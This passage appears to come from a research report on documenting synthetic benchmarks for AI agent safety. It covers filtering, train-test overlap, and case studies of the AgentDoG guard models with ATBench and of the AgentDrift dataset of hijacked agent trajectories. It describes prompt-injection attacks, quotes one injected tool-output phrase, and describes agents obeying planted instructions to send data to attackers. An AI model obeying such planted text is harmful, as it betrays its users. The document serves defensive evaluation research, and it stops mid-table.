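*AgentDoG* reports that its filters kept about 52% of the trajectories. They rejected runs with missing turns, tool calls that software could not parse, incoherent stories, and content that did not match the assigned risk label. A reader can infer from the last reason that the surviving data is more clear-cut than the generator's raw output, because runs that could plausibly fit two labels were more likely to fail the check. A guard trained on such data has few borderline cases to learn from, and a test set that passed through the same filter will not reveal this.

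A reader can conclude little from a rejection count about what a filter missed. Huang and colleagues removed 6,113 exam questions that depended on a missing figure and considered the problem solved. They had checked how often the filter deleted good questions, because those were easy to see. The filter had missed another 2,180 questions, which they found only when they went through all 148 subjects again.

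Huang and colleagues had a worse experience with judges. Of the three models that validated questions, two approved between 92% and 99% of everything they saw, so in effect only the third was screening questions. "Three independent judges approved every item" would have been true but misleading. For another check, they used a judge that had caught every error they had planted in a trial. Documentation can report each judge's rejection rate in one line and its catch rate on planted errors in another.

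A model that labels or filters a test may later be evaluated on it. Four models labeled the 500-trajectory version of *ATBench* by majority vote, and *AgentDoG* ranks three of them (QwQ, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) on the same trajectories. All four agreed on 273 of the 500, and humans spot-checked only a fifth of those. For the rest, the labels depend partly on the votes of models that were later ranked. Helping to label the test does not guarantee a high score, since QwQ reached only 63.0% accuracy, against 90.0% for GPT-5.2 and 87.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. But a reader comparing GPT-5.2 with a model that did no labeling should know that GPT-5.2 helped label the test. Huang and colleagues put a similar note on their leaderboard, next to the score of the model that wrote the questions.

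The most consequential filter keeps only the items that some model failed. Teams do this to make a test harder, but it can also make that model look less safe than an equally safe one. Suppose agents M and N each act unsafely in 200 of 1,000 scenarios, and 100 of those scenarios are the same. If the team keeps only M's 200 failures, M scores 0% and N scores 50%, although both acted safely in 80% of the original scenarios.

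Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on four language-understanding datasets. They used 18 different models in turn as the filter, removed the items that were easy for that model, and tested models on the rest. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The ranking changed with the choice of filter model, and a model scored much lower if it shared a pretrained base with the filter. The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators disagreed. In safety data, these would be cases where reasonable people differ about what the agent should have done.

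Such a filter can also narrow a test by removing examples that test skills the filter model has already mastered, as *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out. If M never wipes a disk without asking, the filter removes every disk-wiping scenario, and the dataset can't be used to check whether a more reckless agent would wipe one.

Filtering with a pool of models reduces the problem, and the effect can be tested. Huang and colleagues kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection, leaving out each model in turn and testing it on the questions selected by the other six. Four middling models scored within three points of the average for the other six. The strongest scored 20.7 points above that average, but it had also been well ahead on the full set. Only two models swapped places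 in the ranking, and they had been less than a point apart on the full set. This is good evidence that the questions are hard for models in general. When authors disclose a failure filter without such a test, a reader should set aside the filter model's own score and treat the scores of closely related models with suspicion. A reader can't work out the corrected score from the entry alone.

### Tools with a common ancestor

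To judge whether a guard was trained on a benchmark's tools, a reader needs to know where each tool came from, not just how many there are. *ATBench* took tools from public APIs (for example on RapidAPI, a marketplace) and from two research collections, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, and added simulated tools to fill gaps. It then standardized the names, arguments and descriptions. *AgentDoG*'s roughly 10,000 training tools also come mainly from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca and have standardized definitions. *AgentDoG* reports that none of its training tools appear in *ATBench*.

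Two libraries can share no tools and still come from the same collection. If a public collection holds six currency converters from different sellers, a team can put three in the training library and three in the test library and truthfully report zero overlap. A guard that has learned how currency converters in this collection behave will be tested on tools similar to those it was trained on. Renaming makes the relation harder to detect, because comparing names won't match "get_fx_rate" with "convert_currency" even if one is a copy of the other. Keeping each tool's original identifier lets anyone trace both libraries back to the collection.

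Tool names are also reused across tests. Mazaheri and Mazaheri extracted names of tools, arguments and domains from the source code of three existing agent tests and gave them to their generator. One of the three was AgentDojo, a widely used test of resistance to injected instructions. A guard trained on AgentDojo runs would therefore have been trained on some of the vocabulary in *AgentAtlas*. A reader knows this only because the appendix gives the source.

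The second half of the entry covers what produces the tool outputs. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, Python functions simulate the tools. Such functions return whatever their programmer wrote. When a language model simulates a tool, the outputs reflect that model's habits, even if people wrote all the requests. A reader can learn from the entry which method the dataset used, but not whether an agent would behave the same way when connected to a real bank.

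### Measuring overlap

A developer reporting overlap first has to specify which training data it checked. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that "the training set" is ambiguous because developers train in stages, such as pretraining on general text, fine-tuning and safety training. A team can truthfully report no overlap between a public test set and its safety examples even if that test set is in the base model's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues ask for one overlap number per test set and a clear account of the method.

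The simplest method looks for identical records. It works better on a fingerprint, a standardized version of each record, than on raw text. Huang and colleagues compared each question together with its answer options in sorted order, so that shuffled options could not hide a match. In TMMLU+, an older benchmark, they found that 136 of the 20,160 test questions also appear word for word in splits meant for training or examples. For agent records, a sensible fingerprint would mask names, dates and sums and list the tool calls in order, but it would still miss reworded records.

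N-gram matching looks for shared runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. Zhang and colleagues list the choices that change the result: the length of the run, whether to compare characters or word fragments, whether to allow small mismatches, and how many matches count as overlap. Stock phrases cause false alarms, and they are common in agent data because every record that uses a tool may repeat the tool's description. The method misses paraphrases, summaries and translations.

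Items made from the same template can also pass a deduplication filter. Mazaheri and Mazaheri drop a new item if its 5-gram overlap with an earlier one exceeds 0.7, where overlap is the number of distinct five-word runs that both texts contain divided by the number in either. A 200-word email has 196 such runs. If a second email differs only in ten scattered words, such as names and amounts, each changed word breaks five runs, so the two emails share 146. The overlap is 146 / (196 + 196 − 146), or about 0.59, so the filter keeps both.

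An embedding model, which produces the kind of numerical vectors that Zheng and colleagues compared, copes better with paraphrase, because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, define an overlap rate that suits this method:

OR(τ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ max over d of sim(bᵢ, d) ≥ τ ]

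OR(τ) is the fraction of the N test items bᵢ whose most similar training record d has a similarity of at least the threshold τ.

Whether a test set appears free of leakage can depend on the similarity threshold. Mou and colleagues took part of their training data and part of their test data from different domains of one source, the Agent Security Bench. They treat a similarity below 0.90 as a sign of no leakage. When only the users' instructions are compared, 99.99% of those test records fall below that threshold, so OR(0.90) is 0.01%. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for the same records is 59%, or 22% if the comparison also covers the tool descriptions. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but misleading, so authors should report several thresholds and print a few of the matched pairs. The entry must also name the embedding model, because similarity scores from different models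 are not on a common scale.

Mou and colleagues also report, as a baseline, that records within the training set resemble each other far more than they resemble the test set. But each record is one step of a run, and all the steps of a run share the same instruction, so a comparison within the training set would find near-perfect matches however the data was split.

The proportions of records with shared tools and with shared taxonomy cells are simple measures that reveal overlap that comparing text misses. The author has to say whether a record counts as shared if one of its tools matches or only if all of them do, and whether a taxonomy cell is a single category or a combination of categories. Neither proportion shows how much the overlap affects a score.

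Training and test data can share structure that none of these methods detects. In the Agent Security Bench records, Mou and colleagues label a step safe if the agent calls an ordinary tool and at least potentially unsafe if it calls an attack tool. They apply this rule to both the three training domains and the seven test domains. A guard that learns to recognize attack tools has learned the rule, even if the training and test data share no tools, phrases or requests. A reader could learn this only from a description of how the labels were assigned.

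### What a 12-point gap means

Overlap is more informative when an author reports separate scores for test items that overlap with the training data and those that don't. Suppose a guard model judges 350 of 400 test trajectories correctly (87.5%). It is right on 230 of the 250 trajectories whose tools appear in its training pool (92%) and on 120 of the other 150 (80%).

The gap is 12 points. To see how much of it could be chance, treat the trajectories as independent and compute the standard error of the difference:

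√(0.92 × 0.08 / 250 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 150) ≈ 0.037

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, to each side, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 19 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the observed gap.

The independence assumption needs checking. *ATBench*, for example, includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. If a whole scenario is easy or hard for a guard, its two results tend to be both right or both wrong, and the interval should be wider. If the guard flags the scenario whatever the agent does, it always gets one version right and the other wrong, and the interval should be narrower. It is safer to resample whole scenarios when computing the interval, which is possible only if the dataset identifies which records belong to the same scenario.

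Even a gap that is clearly real may have nothing to do with training. Familiar tools tend to be popular ones, such as mail and calendars, and trajectories about them may simply be easier to judge. The way to find out is to score the same base model before its safety training, with the same prompt, on both groups. Here are two results it might give:

| | Familiar tools | Other tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
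| Trained guard | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Untrained model, case A | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Untrained model, case B | 70% | 70% | None |

In case A, training added 12 points to both groups. The familiar-tool trajectories were easier from the start, so training does not explain the gap. In case B, training added 22 points to the guard's score on familiar tools and 10 on unfamiliar ones, a difference of 12 points.

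That extra gain has its own margin of error. If the author publishes only the four percentages, a reader has to treat the two models' results as independent, and the interval runs from about 0 to 24 points. Results for each trajectory allow a tighter estimate. If training corrected 60 of the untrained model's errors in the first group and 20 in the second, and introduced 5 new errors in each, the interval shrinks to about 3 to 21 points.

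Baseline scores can change what a reader concludes from Mou and colleagues' results. Training improved their guard's accuracy most on AgentDojo, by 48 points (from 44% to 92%), compared with 43 points on the Agent Security Bench (52% to 95%) and 17 on AgentHarm (68% to 85%). Only the Agent Security Bench records share a source with the training data. Without the untrained model's scores, the guard's higher final accuracy on those records might suggest that it benefited most from familiar data.

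These gains may also partly reflect the share of safe steps in each dataset. In AgentDojo, 71% of the steps are safe, and the untrained model flagged most of them along with almost every unsafe step. It therefore scored badly, which left a lot of room for training to help. In AgentHarm, only 28% of the steps are safe, so flagging safe steps lowers the score less. Authors should compare groups with similar shares of safe items, or report results for safe and unsafe items separately.

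A baseline also cannot remove familiarity the base model already had from sources such as public tool documentation in its pretraining data. The familiar-tool group may differ in other ways that matter to training, such as containing more of the risk categories in the pool. Zheng and colleagues retrained without the shared tools, which tests more directly whether the tools are responsible.

The cause hardly matters to a firm whose agents use tools outside the training pool. Such a firm should plan around the 80% (interval about 74% to 86%) rather than the overall 87.5%, because the overall figure depends on how many familiar tools the author happened to include.

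### A specimen entry

The entry below documents a test set, Backoffice-400, and the guard from the worked example, here called Porter, with case B as its baseline. Every model and collection in it is fictional. The entry discloses two weaknesses: a shared tool collection and a borrowed worked example. A reader who knows about both could accept that Porter handles new requests but doubt that the 87.5% figure would hold for unfamiliar tools.

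| Field | Entry for Backoffice-400 |
|---|---|
| Generator model | Corvid 2 (version of 14 August 2026, temperature 0.8) wrote all requests, plans and agent actions, and 80 tools' outputs, between 1 and 9 September 2026. Lark 1.5 (version of 2 July 2026, temperature 0) judged the drafts. A different model, Heron 3, wrote Porter's training pool. |
| Prompts | The repository contains all four prompts and both worked examples. One example, about changed bank details, also appears in the prompts behind Porter's training pool. Its phrase "before the long weekend" occurs in 11 of the 400 records. |
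| Seed taxonomy | Six risk sources, five failure types and four harms, which the team adapted from its own incident reports. Rules exclude 30 of the 120 combinations, and the pipeline samples the other 90 evenly. The 200 unsafe records cover 72 combinations. Reviewers moved 22 records to a different combination from the one sampled. |
| Filtering steps | From 1,000 drafts, format rules rejected 180, Lark 1.5 rejected 310 as implausible or mislabeled, a near-duplicate search removed 70, and two human reviewers removed 40. Lark 1.5 caught 46 of 50 planted label errors. No filter depended on whether any model failed an item. Lark 1.5 should not appear in rankings without a note. |
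| Tool environment | 120 tools. The team took 90 from the public collection ToolShelf (March 2026 release) and renamed them, and wrote 30 itself. A file maps new names to original identifiers. Python code produces the outputs of 40 tools, and Corvid 2 imitates the other 80. |
| Overlap with training pools | Pool: all 12,000 records in Porter's safety training. The pretraining data of its base model is unknown, because the developer has not published it. Exact matches after masking names, dates and sums: 0 of 400. Nearest user request, with the embedding model Finch 1: 2 of 400 at 0.90 or above, 148 at 0.80 or above. Tools: 250 of 400 records call at least one tool whose ToolShelf original is in the pool. Taxonomy: the pool covers 54 of the 72 combinations. Porter's accuracy: 92% on the 250 records, 80% on the other 150. Untrained base model: 70% on both. Results for each record are in the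 repository. |

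## A guard model and its benchmark from one pipeline: AgentDoG and ATBench

In 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory released AgentDoG, a guard model, and ATBench, a benchmark for guard models. It used one pipeline to generate the data for both. AgentDoG ranked first in the earliest published ATBench results, which covered 500 trajectories, but lost its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a later release with 1,000 trajectories. The lab itself disclosed the shared pipeline and published enough detail for readers to test several explanations for the change.

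### What "held out" covers

AgentDoG's pipeline works much like StepGen. A planner turns a sampled risk and a set of tools into a structured plan, and separate generators then write the user's request, the agent's replies and the tools' outputs. The team reports that the resulting dataset has more than 100,000 trajectories, but doesn't report how many it used to train the guard.

*AgentDoG* states that the 500 test trajectories came from the same pipeline, were used only for evaluation, and used tools from a library of 2,292 definitions kept separate from the training tools. If so, the guard cannot have memorized the test trajectories or learned which of their tools tend to appear in unsafe runs. The separate library makes the test stricter than a random split of one dataset would be.

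The training data and the benchmark still share the rest of the pipeline. Both cover the same risk categories, so no category in the test is new to the guard. Both use the same planner design and the same method of inserting malicious text into tool outputs. According to the source list in *ATBench*, they also share two public tool collections. The team does not say how it checked for overlap.

Two of the printed examples share a phrase that may be a trace of the shared pipeline. In a trajectory from the 500-case release, about charging stations for delivery vans, a tool output includes the words "Original data has been modified. Recommended action: proceed without verification." A trajectory from the 1,000-case release, about a funding decision for a company, contains the same words. Neither example is training data, but the phrase probably comes from a template or from a tendency of the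 model that generated the tool outputs, and either could have put it in the training data too. The phrase alone would not reveal the label, because safe trajectories contain similar injected text.

### Scores on the two releases

The table compares GPT-5.2 with AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, the version of the guard built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe runs that a model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures. The team trained a separate version of the guard for the detailed diagnoses on the 500-case release.

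| Measure (%) | AgentDoG, 500 cases | GPT-5.2, 500 cases | AgentDoG, 1,000 cases | GPT-5.2, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Accuracy | 92.8 | 90.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Unsafe runs caught | 95.6 | 97.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 10 | 18 | 61 | 41 |
| Correct risk source | 82.0 | 41.6 | 46.8 | 29.5 |
| Correct failure mode | 32.4 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
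| Correct harm | 58.4 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 26.8 |

On the 500-case release, AgentDoG's lead in accuracy is 14 trajectories, which is small enough to be chance, but its 40-point lead in naming the risk source is too large to be chance.

On the 1,000-case release, the F1 scores make the guard look better than it is. A model that labeled every run unsafe would score 66.4, about five points below AgentDoG. The guard still catches most unsafe runs, but it now also flags 61% of safe ones, so a firm that used it to block actions would stop most of its agents' legitimate work.

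### Did the shared pipeline raise the guard's score?

One way to check whether the shared pipeline affects AgentDoG's scores is to compare the guard with its base model on benchmarks from different sources. The team trained versions of AgentDoG from three base models and tested each on ATBench and on two benchmarks from other research groups, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety. The table shows accuracy before and after safety training.

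| Base model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4 → 91.8 (+23.4) | 60.9 → 80.4 (+19.5) | 61.6 → 92.8 (+31.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 → 91.7 (+23.3) | 58.8 → 79.8 (+21.0) | 59.4 → 87.4 (+28.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 → 78.2 (+24.5) | 55.2 → 81.1 (+25.9) | 49.6 → 87.6 (+38.0) |

All three models gained most on ATBench, the benchmark from their own pipeline, and that gain was 5 to 12 points larger than their next-largest. This would be expected from a shared origin, though part of the difference may come from how much room each benchmark left for improvement. No model in the comparison exceeded 81.1% on ASSE-Safety, and the two Qwen models started higher on R-Judge than on ATBench. Training removed a slightly larger share of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on R-Judge (74%) than on ATBench (69%).

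The guard's gains of about 20 to 25 points on other groups' data are good evidence that it learned something general. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B also slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 on both outside benchmarks. Coming from the same pipeline as the benchmark may have added several points to its score on the 500-case release, but is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The 1,000-case release came from a revised pipeline that built paired safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario and added long runs in which a risk introduced early takes effect several turns later. AgentDoG's accuracy fell by 28.8 points, the largest drop of any model with published scores on both releases. Its gain over its base model shrank from 31 points to 8. A guard that had learned patterns specific to the original pipeline would lose accuracy in this way when those patterns changed.

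The outcome summaries could have been one such habit. In the original pipeline, each run ends with a summary of how the agent stopped the attack or how the attack succeeded, and *AgentDoG* lists these summaries among the parts of a finished trajectory. If the summaries were in the guard's input, the guard could have learned to rely on them for its verdict. GPT-5.2 could have used them too, which might help explain why both models did so well on the 500-case release. The description of the revised pipeline doesn't mention a summary step.

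### Was the new release simply harder?

Greater difficulty explains part of the drop, because models without AgentDoG's training also did worse. GPT-5.2 lost 21 points of accuracy, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, lost 25.4, nearly as much as AgentDoG. Qwen3-235B's false-alarm rate also rose from under 1% to 45%. A guard from an unrelated pipeline could therefore have lost most of the accuracy that AgentDoG lost.

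But the new release was not harder for every model. Google's Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 76% accuracy, and its F1 rose from 68.1 to 74.9. The older guard LlamaGuard4 had 58.1% accuracy on both releases. Other models' accuracy barely dropped because it had started close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

The team attributes the difficulty partly to long contexts and delayed triggers, but AgentDoG's results do not fit this explanation. The guard was right on 98% of the cases chosen to test the two together, far above its overall accuracy of 64%. GPT-5.4, the model with the highest F1 in the comparison, scored 96% on these cases and 73.7% overall. *ATBench* does not report the proportion of unsafe runs in this subset. If most were unsafe, a guard that flags many runs would score well whether or not it detected the delayed risk.

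AgentDoG's main problem is false alarms on runs labeled safe, so it matters whether those labels are correct. Five reviewers from the author team checked all 1,000 trajectories and changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts. However, they were checking existing labels, which may have influenced them. *ATBench* also reports a study in which three graduate students independently labeled 50 trajectories, but it covered only the detailed labels of unsafe runs. A similar blind check of the safe runs would show whether any of AgentDoG's apparent false alarms are correct.

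### An advantage from knowing the labels

Training on the label scheme can explain a large lead in diagnosis even if the guard learned nothing specific to the pipeline. AgentDoG's training examples were labeled with the lab's own categories, while GPT-5.2 saw those categories only in the test prompt. A model needs practice to learn conventions such as choosing the earliest cause when several seem to apply. The scores fit this explanation, since AgentDoG led by far more on risk sources than on verdicts and kept a 17-point lead on risk sources after losing its lead on verdicts.

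The guard's proportional drop on risk sources is also unremarkable. On the 1,000-case release, the guard kept 57% of its earlier score, while GPT-5.2 kept 71%, Gemini-3-Flash 48% and Qwen3-235B 36%.

Still, learning the label scheme is hard to separate from learning the pipeline's patterns. The sampled risk source determines where the malicious text goes, such as the user's request, a tool's description or a tool's output, and quality control rejects trajectories where it appears in the wrong place. A guard can therefore learn to infer the risk-source label from the position of suspicious text. The label partly means that position, but the two may not match as neatly in real incidents.

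People can apply the categories reasonably well from the written definitions. The three graduate students matched the final risk source in 84.7% of cases and the failure mode in 67.3%. AgentDoG matched them in 46.8% and 16.5% of cases on the full set of unsafe runs. Applying the same categories to R-Judge's trajectories would help separate the two explanations. If AgentDoG kept its lead over GPT-5.2 there, familiarity with the pipeline could not be the main cause.

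The test prompts also favored AgentDoG to some degree. General models answered in the template that the team had used to train AgentDoG. Most rival guards used their own templates, which match their training but don't always fit the task. Qwen3Guard's template, for example, covers only the assistant's last response, so the model's F1 of 0.8 on the 1,000-case release is weak evidence of how well it could judge a whole trajectory.

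### The labelers and the generator as contestants

GPT-5.2, QwQ and Gemini 3 Pro helped label the 500-case release. Any advantage they gained from this would have worked against AgentDoG, so it cannot explain AgentDoG's lead. It might explain some of GPT-5.2's drop on the 1,000-case release, since *ATBench* describes no vote by models for that release. QwQ lost only 5 points of accuracy, but it had started at 63%.

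The votes seem to have given these models little advantage on the detailed labels. GPT-5.2 matched the final risk source in 41.6% of cases and QwQ in 23.2%. On failure modes, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ matched 20.4%, 17.6% and 14.4% of the final labels. If at least two of the four models had voted for every final failure-mode label and answered the same way in the test, their match rates would add up to at least 200%. Even if the fourth labeler, DeepSeek-V3.2, had matched every label, the total would be only 152%. So for at least about a quarter of the failure-mode labels, either people settled the label or the models later gave different answers. *AgentDoG* reports that people resolved ties but not how many.

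*ATBench* names Qwen3-235B-A22B as the model that generated its trajectories, and tests a version of the same model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. That version judged 59.2% of the trajectories correctly and named the right risk source in 7.0% of the unsafe ones, so there is no sign that it benefited from the overlap. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B also belongs to the Qwen3 family, so its base model may share some tendencies with the generator. Readers can consider these possibilities only because the paper names the generator.

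### What the papers and their appendices disclose

*AgentDoG* does not name the model that wrote its training trajectories or the 500 test cases. If that was also Qwen3-235B-A22B, the guard was trained on text from the same model that wrote the 1,000-case release on which it was later tested. The table compares the two papers against the six disclosures.

| Disclosure | *AgentDoG*: training data and 500 cases | *ATBench*: 1,000 cases |
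|---|---|---|
| Generator model | Not named | Named, without dates or sampling settings |
| Prompts | Full prompts for quality scoring, labeling and evaluation, but none for generation | Full prompts for evaluation, but none for generation or filtering |
| Seed taxonomy | All categories defined, with charts of their frequency | All categories defined, with rules for choosing among them |
| Filtering steps | Criteria, overall pass rate for the pipeline, names of the labelers, human review | Criteria and a full count of human corrections, but no rejection counts |
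| Tool environment | Size of both libraries, sources of the training tools | Sources and size of the pool |
| Overlap | No shared tools, with no method given | No statement about AgentDoG's training data |

The missing generation prompts matter most for judging shared patterns. With them, a reader could see whether the repeated warning about modified data was a fixed template, and whether the revised pipeline changed the instructions for safe endings. The published prompts include the one for quality scoring, which instructs the model to ignore safety. This filter therefore had no instruction to favor trajectories with obvious verdicts, though a separate filter checked whether each trajectory fitted its assigned labels.

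*ATBench* also acknowledges that a model trained on synthetic trajectories might exploit artifacts of the generation process, and it warns against treating the benchmark as equivalent to records of deployed agents. It attributes part of the low scores on failure modes to categories that are hard to tell apart, citing the students' lower agreement as evidence.

*AgentDoG* says that the benchmark's tools are separate from the training tools, but only for the 500-case library. *ATBench* does not repeat this assurance for the 1,000-case release, whose tool pool is about a third larger than the set of tools in the 500 cases. The new tools may well be separate from the training tools, but a reader cannot assume so.

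*ATBench* also does not say whether the new release includes the 500 earlier cases. The scores suggest that it does not include them unchanged. AgentDoG was right on 464 of the 500 earlier cases and on 640 of the 1,000 cases in the new release. If the new release contained the earlier cases unchanged, AgentDoG would have been right on only 176 of the other 500, far worse than guessing.

The papers give several tool counts, mostly because the counts cover different things. For the 500-case release, the library has 2,292 definitions, 1,575 tools are available to the agent across the trajectories, and the agent calls 1,357 of them. For the 1,000-case release, 2,084 tools are available and the agent calls 1,954. An appendix to *AgentDoG* gives 1,577 "unique tool identifiers", which may be a slightly different count of the available tools. The introduction gives 2,157 without explanation.

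The counts for other groups' benchmarks changed as well. *AgentDoG* reports 180 tools in ASSE-Safety, while *ATBench* reports 903. The training library of about 10,000 tools is therefore either 55 or 11 times as large as that benchmark's tool set. A published list of tools would settle such differences and let others check the claim of zero overlap.

### What later releases inherit

In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) from the same lab extend the benchmark to two widely used agents. ATBench-Claw covers OpenClaw, which works across a user's files, accounts and messaging services, and ATBench-Codex covers OpenAI's coding agent. They describe the generation engine as unchanged and adapt it by adding risk categories, such as instructions hidden in a code repository and messages sent to the wrong recipient.

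The paper's taxonomy tables are exemplary because they preserve the original definitions and mark every addition, so a reader can see which risks are new. But the paper does not name the generator, describe the filtering, or state whether ATBench's tools are separate from AgentDoG's training tools.

AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, with 87.2% on ATBench-Claw and 82.2% on ATBench-Codex. The next-best models scored 83.8% and 78.0%. The comparison excludes closed models such as GPT-5.2. These results suggest that the guard handles new risk categories and record formats well, but they cannot show how it would perform on another group's data, because the engine is the same. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing results on common and unseen OpenClaw tools, which would be a useful test of familiarity, but they report no such comparison.

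*AgentDoG 1.5* describes a new generation of guards, which the lab trained on about 1,000 examples from an extended version of the pipeline. The pool behind those examples covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, the same totals as the original taxonomy plus all the additions for OpenClaw and Codex. The lab therefore probably trained the new guards on every category in all three benchmarks. It also gave them extra training on the record formats of OpenClaw and Codex before testing them on ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex.

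The main 4-billion-parameter guard in the new series reached 72.4% accuracy on the 1,000-case release, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. It identified the correct risk source in 75.2% of unsafe runs, up from 46.8%, and flagged about 35% of safe runs, down from 61%. On R-Judge, its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.8% for its predecessor. An improvement that appears only on the lab's own benchmark could come from familiarity with the revised pipeline. But R-Judge left less room for improvement, and the new guard also has a different base model, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

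A variant that combines verdicts and diagnoses in one model did even better on verdicts, with 78.4% accuracy and an F1 of 77.7, ahead of GPT-5.4's 76.7. But it identified the right risk source in only 24.1% of cases. The lab says it did not tune this variant carefully for diagnosis. Training on the lab's labels therefore does not guarantee a high score on them.

The new training process also adds two steps to the data's provenance. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning that accompanies each training example, and the lab then compared its own model with GPT-5.4. The lab chose its 1,000 examples by estimating which ones would push the model most strongly toward correct answers on a small set of target prompts. The main text does not give the source of those prompts. If they resembled ATBench, the selection would favor training data that suits the benchmark, even if the two had no items in common.

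The pipeline's output now trains agents too. The lab generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories, used AgentDoG 1.5 to select 28,705 safe ones, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these and 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples. It then tested the agent on other groups' benchmarks. The agent's score for harmful behavior on AgentHarm fell from 57.5% to 20.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed on AgentDyn, a test with changing tool environments, also fell, from 49.4% to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone lowered that share to 25.0%, so the safety data accounts for only part of the loss. ATBench could not have measured this loss because it consists of finished runs.

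## A datasheet that exposes its own dataset's leak: AgentDrift

AgentDrift is a synthetic dataset for training and testing detectors that read an agent's trajectory and decide whether a planted instruction has hijacked the agent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, of Northern Arizona University, released it in September 2026 with a datasheet and Croissant metadata. In most of the dataset, the names of fictional people and companies predict whether the attack succeeded, so a detector could score well without looking at what the agent did. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found this leak, traced it to the timing of their generation jobs and published the figures in the body of their paper, but the leak is missing from the datasheet in its appendix.

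### The construction record

The dataset has 12,536 trajectories from five domains (email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records), and each of their 71,024 steps is labeled. There are six kinds of trajectory. In the 4,000 benign ones, nothing unusual happens. Another 5,536 cover three attack patterns, in which the agent obeys a planted instruction to the end of the run, for a step or two before it recovers, or in a single later step. In 1,500 failed attacks the agent refuses, and the remaining 1,500 trajectories are "hard negatives" that contain harmless text that looks suspicious.

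A compressed version of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the data between April and June 2026, at temperature 0.8. Each call produced a whole trajectory and its labels, and the prompt for each kind of trajectory specified the order of the labels.

The model wrote 15,900 candidates, and a validation program accepted 78.8% of them. Of the 3,364 rejected candidates, 2,838 called a tool outside the domain's fixed list, 513 were not valid JSON, and 13 lacked a required field. The five lists contain 103 tools.

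The reasons for rejection explain why banking has only 256 trajectories in which the agent obeys to the end, while the other four domains have 720 each. The model kept trying to email data to the attacker, but the banking tool list has nothing for sending messages, so the job rejected 2,160 candidates and stopped at its limit. The remaining banking attacks are those the model wrote some other way, which comparisons between domains need to take into account.

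Pinjari and Saint-Germain then had the same model review every accepted trajectory, but its verdicts were useless for checking labels. It approved 89.6% of the benign trajectories, but only 3.6% of those in which the agent obeys to the end and only six of the 1,500 hard negatives. It often objected to the order of the labels, which a program had found correct in every record. In the hard negatives, it mistook harmless text for an attack, the error these records are meant to provoke in a weak detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not filter on these verdicts. Doing so would have removed almost all the hard negatives.

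StepGen's filter also relies on the model that wrote the data. The filter judges different qualities, so the AgentDrift result does not show that it fails, but the result is a reason to compare the filter's judgments with human ones.

The evidence for AgentDrift's labels is therefore mainly a hand audit of 1,200 trajectories, 200 of each kind, in which 99.6% had every step labeled correctly. The true error rate may be somewhat higher. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a detector on the dataset and examined all 26 errors it made on 1,722 test trajectories. In nine of the 12 attacks the detector missed, the tool output labeled as the entry point contained no readable instruction. Those nine make up 0.5% of the test set, compared with the audit's 0.4% error rate. The trajectories that the detector classified correctly may include more such cases.

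### How the timing of the jobs caused the leak

Each trajectory takes place in a "world", which consists of a fictional user with a name, an employer, an email address and three or four contacts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain meant to have 50 worlds per domain, which all six kinds of trajectory would share. The leak arose as follows:

1. A computing cluster ran 30 generation jobs, one for each combination of domain and kind of trajectory. One job wrote only medical trajectories in which the agent obeys to the end, for example.
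2. A job that found no saved worlds for its domain generated a pool of 50 and saved it to disk for later jobs.
3. The cluster launched a domain's six jobs together. In four domains, jobs started before any pool was on disk, so they generated their own.
4. Each of these jobs then wrote a single kind of trajectory about its own fictional people.
5. After merging the results, a script shuffled the trajectories within each category and domain and divided them into training, validation and test sets. It ignored worlds, so the same people appear in training and test data.

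The medical job in the first step generated 720 trajectories across about 50 worlds, or roughly 14 per world. For a typical fictional user in that pool, about ten trajectories are in the training set and two are in the test set, and the agent obeys the attacker in all of them. A detector that has memorized the user's name can classify both test trajectories correctly without reading any tool calls.

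To measure the leak, Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a lookup table instead of a model. For each test trajectory, it looks up the trajectory's world in the training data and predicts that world's most common category. If the world isn't there, it predicts "benign". The table below shows how often these predictions correctly separate attacked trajectories from all others.

| Domain | Distinct worlds | Lookup accuracy |
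|---|---|---|
| Email | 47 | 47.7% |
| Banking | 287 | 96.9% |
| Web | 271 | 93.3% |
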